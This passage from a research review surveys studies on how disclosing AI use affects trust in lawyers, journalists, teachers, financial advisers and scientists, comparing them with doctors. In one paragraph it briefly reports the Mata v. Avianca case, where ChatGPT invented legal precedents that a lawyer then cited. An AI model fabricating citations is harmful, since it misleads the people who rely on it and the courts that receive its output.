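Scientific findings are even harder for most people to check. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes research in which people who understood less about how AI works were much more likely to change their decisions to match its answer, often against the stated views of experts. Such overreliance could make people lose trust in experts who are right. But those people may not have thought less of scientists, since they may have taken the AI's answer as a summary of what scientists believe.

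### Work that only a licensed professional may do

A patient who prefers a chatbot's advice still needs a doctor for a prescription, but people can generally represent themselves in court. A chatbot that drafts a claim and suggests arguments could therefore replace more of a lawyer's work than a doctor's, so Freidson's argument that licensing protects a profession should apply less well to lawyers who handle small disputes.

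In an earlier survey that Schneiders and colleagues cite, 45 percent of people said they would be likely to use a large language model for legal advice. The share was 25 percent for civil disputes and 58 percent for tenancy law. These people were describing what they expected to do, and many of them might never have paid a lawyer. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a small deposit, for example, may be unable to justify a lawyer's fee.

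None of the participants in the three experiments was arguing their own case. To study people who represent themselves, researchers would have to compare those who use a chatbot with those who don't, and ask both groups how much they trust lawyers before and after the case. A person who loses after following a chatbot's advice might respect lawyers more.

Journalists need no licence in most democracies, so they depend more directly on their readers' trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how news sites disclose their use of AI, describes earlier research in which people had less trust in outlets that published AI-generated news. In the study's own interviews, trust was the main influence on whether readers would subscribe, but whether they checked an article's sources depended more on their interest in the topic. Readers who check a journalist's claims may therefore be curious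 rather than distrustful, as may patients who ask a chatbot about a diagnosis.

### What a mistake costs

Lawyers have already made expensive mistakes with AI. In the American case Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer suing an airline for an injured client cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented, and the court rebuked him. Judges and opposing lawyers have reason to check every citation, so such a mistake is more likely to be discovered than a doctor's wrong diagnosis. These stories could damage lawyers' reputation, but Schneiders and colleagues, who describe the case, didn't measure whether they have.

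Even a mistake that does little harm can reduce trust. In the academic advising experiment, Kim and colleagues found a large drop in trust after an adviser overlooked a course rule, although every student ended up with a valid schedule. News readers, however, seem to react more strongly when the subject is more serious. In the research on news outlets, political outlets lost more trust than entertainment outlets.

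Bad financial advice can cost people their savings, and clients may find it hard to tell from bad luck, because sensible investments also lose money. In one experiment from *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed the use of AI, as Ober reports. The experiment tested how advertising affected trust in a company, and trust in a personal financial adviser might respond differently.

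### Relationships and the appearance of effort

In another of Schilke and Reimann's experiments, students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Glessmer (2025) reports that the experiment also included a professor who used a teaching assistant, which helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of handing over the work. Most teachers see their students for months, though, so students have other evidence for judging them. Clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI fell by 20 percent.

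The 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants, including legal analysts and hiring managers. Disclosing AI use lowered trust less among people who liked technology or thought AI was highly accurate, but it still lowered it. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, still lowered trust.

People may not believe such reassurances. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to punish others who had used a language model for a task. They punished low use more harshly when it was self-reported than when they could observe it. The people punished were peers rather than professionals, but a lawyer who reports using AI only to check spelling may face the same suspicion.

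*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examined why disclosing AI use reduces trust. The researchers first asked 130 Americans about an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate, describing it as unusual, insincere or a way of avoiding work. One wrote that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology".

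The researchers then had 94 people imagine working at a warehouse and reading a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 when ChatGPT had drafted the letter and 2.81 when nothing was said about AI, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.9 standard deviations. A repeat of the experiment found the same pattern. People particularly expect personal attention in a dismissal letter, so the result may exaggerate how much trust is lost when AI is used for routine work.

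Schilke and Reimann point out that their participants were judging people they barely knew. A student who has had a good teacher all year might not care if the teacher used AI to mark one essay. Schilke and Reimann also expect the loss of trust to shrink as AI becomes a normal part of work, because people would no longer find its use unusual enough to question.

Students may also behave differently when they think a person is paying attention to their work. In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, 148 people completed a creative coding tutorial with feedback from the same language model. The researchers told some that the feedback came from AI and others that it came from a human teaching assistant. Those told it came from AI rated it as highly useful but put in less effort than those who believed a human was involved. Participants who doubted that the assistant was human did worse than those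 who knew the feedback came from AI. Teachers who pass off a chatbot's comments as their own may therefore lose more than teachers who admit using one.

Institutions may face a similar choice when they use AI in public health messages. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people. Disclosing AI's role at the start made a message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility. Revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. When nobody mentioned AI, people didn't suspect it.

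### Scientists who use AI

Scientists' use of AI is a useful test because most people judge scientists without ever meeting them. Niszczota and Conway (2023), in *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI*, asked 402 people to consider a researcher who delegated parts of a project to either a doctoral student or a language model. People rated using the model as less acceptable, by 0.78 standard deviations, and had less trust in the researcher who used it to oversee future projects. The researcher delegated work in both cases, so delegation alone can't explain the difference. However, a doctoral student learns from the work, and some people may have objected to denying a student that chance.

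In *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, a representative survey of 1,465 people in Britain, 77 percent supported public funding for science in general, but only 42 percent supported it when researchers used generative AI. Between 34 and 40 percent said they would trust the science and the scientists less. Support for funding fell most among people who were younger, politically liberal or more knowledgeable about science. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and many may already trust findings that researchers produced with AI's help.

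Readers with technical expertise can react very differently. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed summaries of machine learning papers to 69 people trained in the field, all of whom had used language models. Some knew how much AI had contributed, and the others had to guess. On a scale from -2 to 2, trust in AI-edited summaries averaged 0.83 among readers who knew and 0.28 among those who guessed. For summaries written entirely by AI, the averages were almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.51.

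Readers who knew the source also trusted human-written summaries more, at 0.78 compared with 0.38. Having to guess may have made the other readers suspicious of every summary, especially as they identified the source correctly only 35 times out of 98. The result may therefore show that readers dislike uncertainty about AI, not that they welcome its use.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Schilke and Reimann, because most of the questions were about the summary rather than its author. Akpinar and colleagues describe another study in which an AI label didn't change trust in the quality of a text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries, also found that readers didn't distrust posts about research when they knew AI had written them.

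AI can even improve scientists' public image. *From complexity to clarity* compared researchers' own summaries of their studies with simpler versions written by AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* that people who read the AI versions considered the scientists more credible and trustworthy. Scientists might gain just as much by writing more clearly themselves.

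### How the findings compare with those for doctors

The most consistent similarity with medicine is that people often prefer AI's text when they don't know its source but think less of a professional who admits using AI. Their reasons are similar too, as Schilke and Reimann's participants complained about a lack of effort, and participants in the CareBot experiment thought a doctor was lazier after an AI confirmed the doctor's advice. Outside medicine, people who believe AI is accurate penalise its use less, which fits with the experiment on AI diagnosis of rashes, where accuracy was also important.

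Disclosing AI use has a less consistent effect. People thought no less of legal advice when they knew it came from ChatGPT, but they usually rated medical advice lower when it was labelled as AI's. Machine learning experts trusted summaries labelled as AI-edited, whereas medical students thought less of doctors who used computer aids. The experiment with medical students was from 2007, so the difference may reflect changing attitudes to computers as much as a difference between professions. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosing AI in advertising had both positive and negative effects. The disclosure experiments it reviews used only American, Dutch and British participants.

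The evidence outside medicine is much thinner. The main legal experiments had 288 participants, while the Sichuan hospital trial covered 11,666 real visits. Medical researchers have also asked AI users about their own doctors, whereas the experiments described here mostly used strangers or invented professionals. Use.AI's survey covered several occupations, but TechSpot reports only combined results, which don't show whether people check a teacher more or less often than a doctor.
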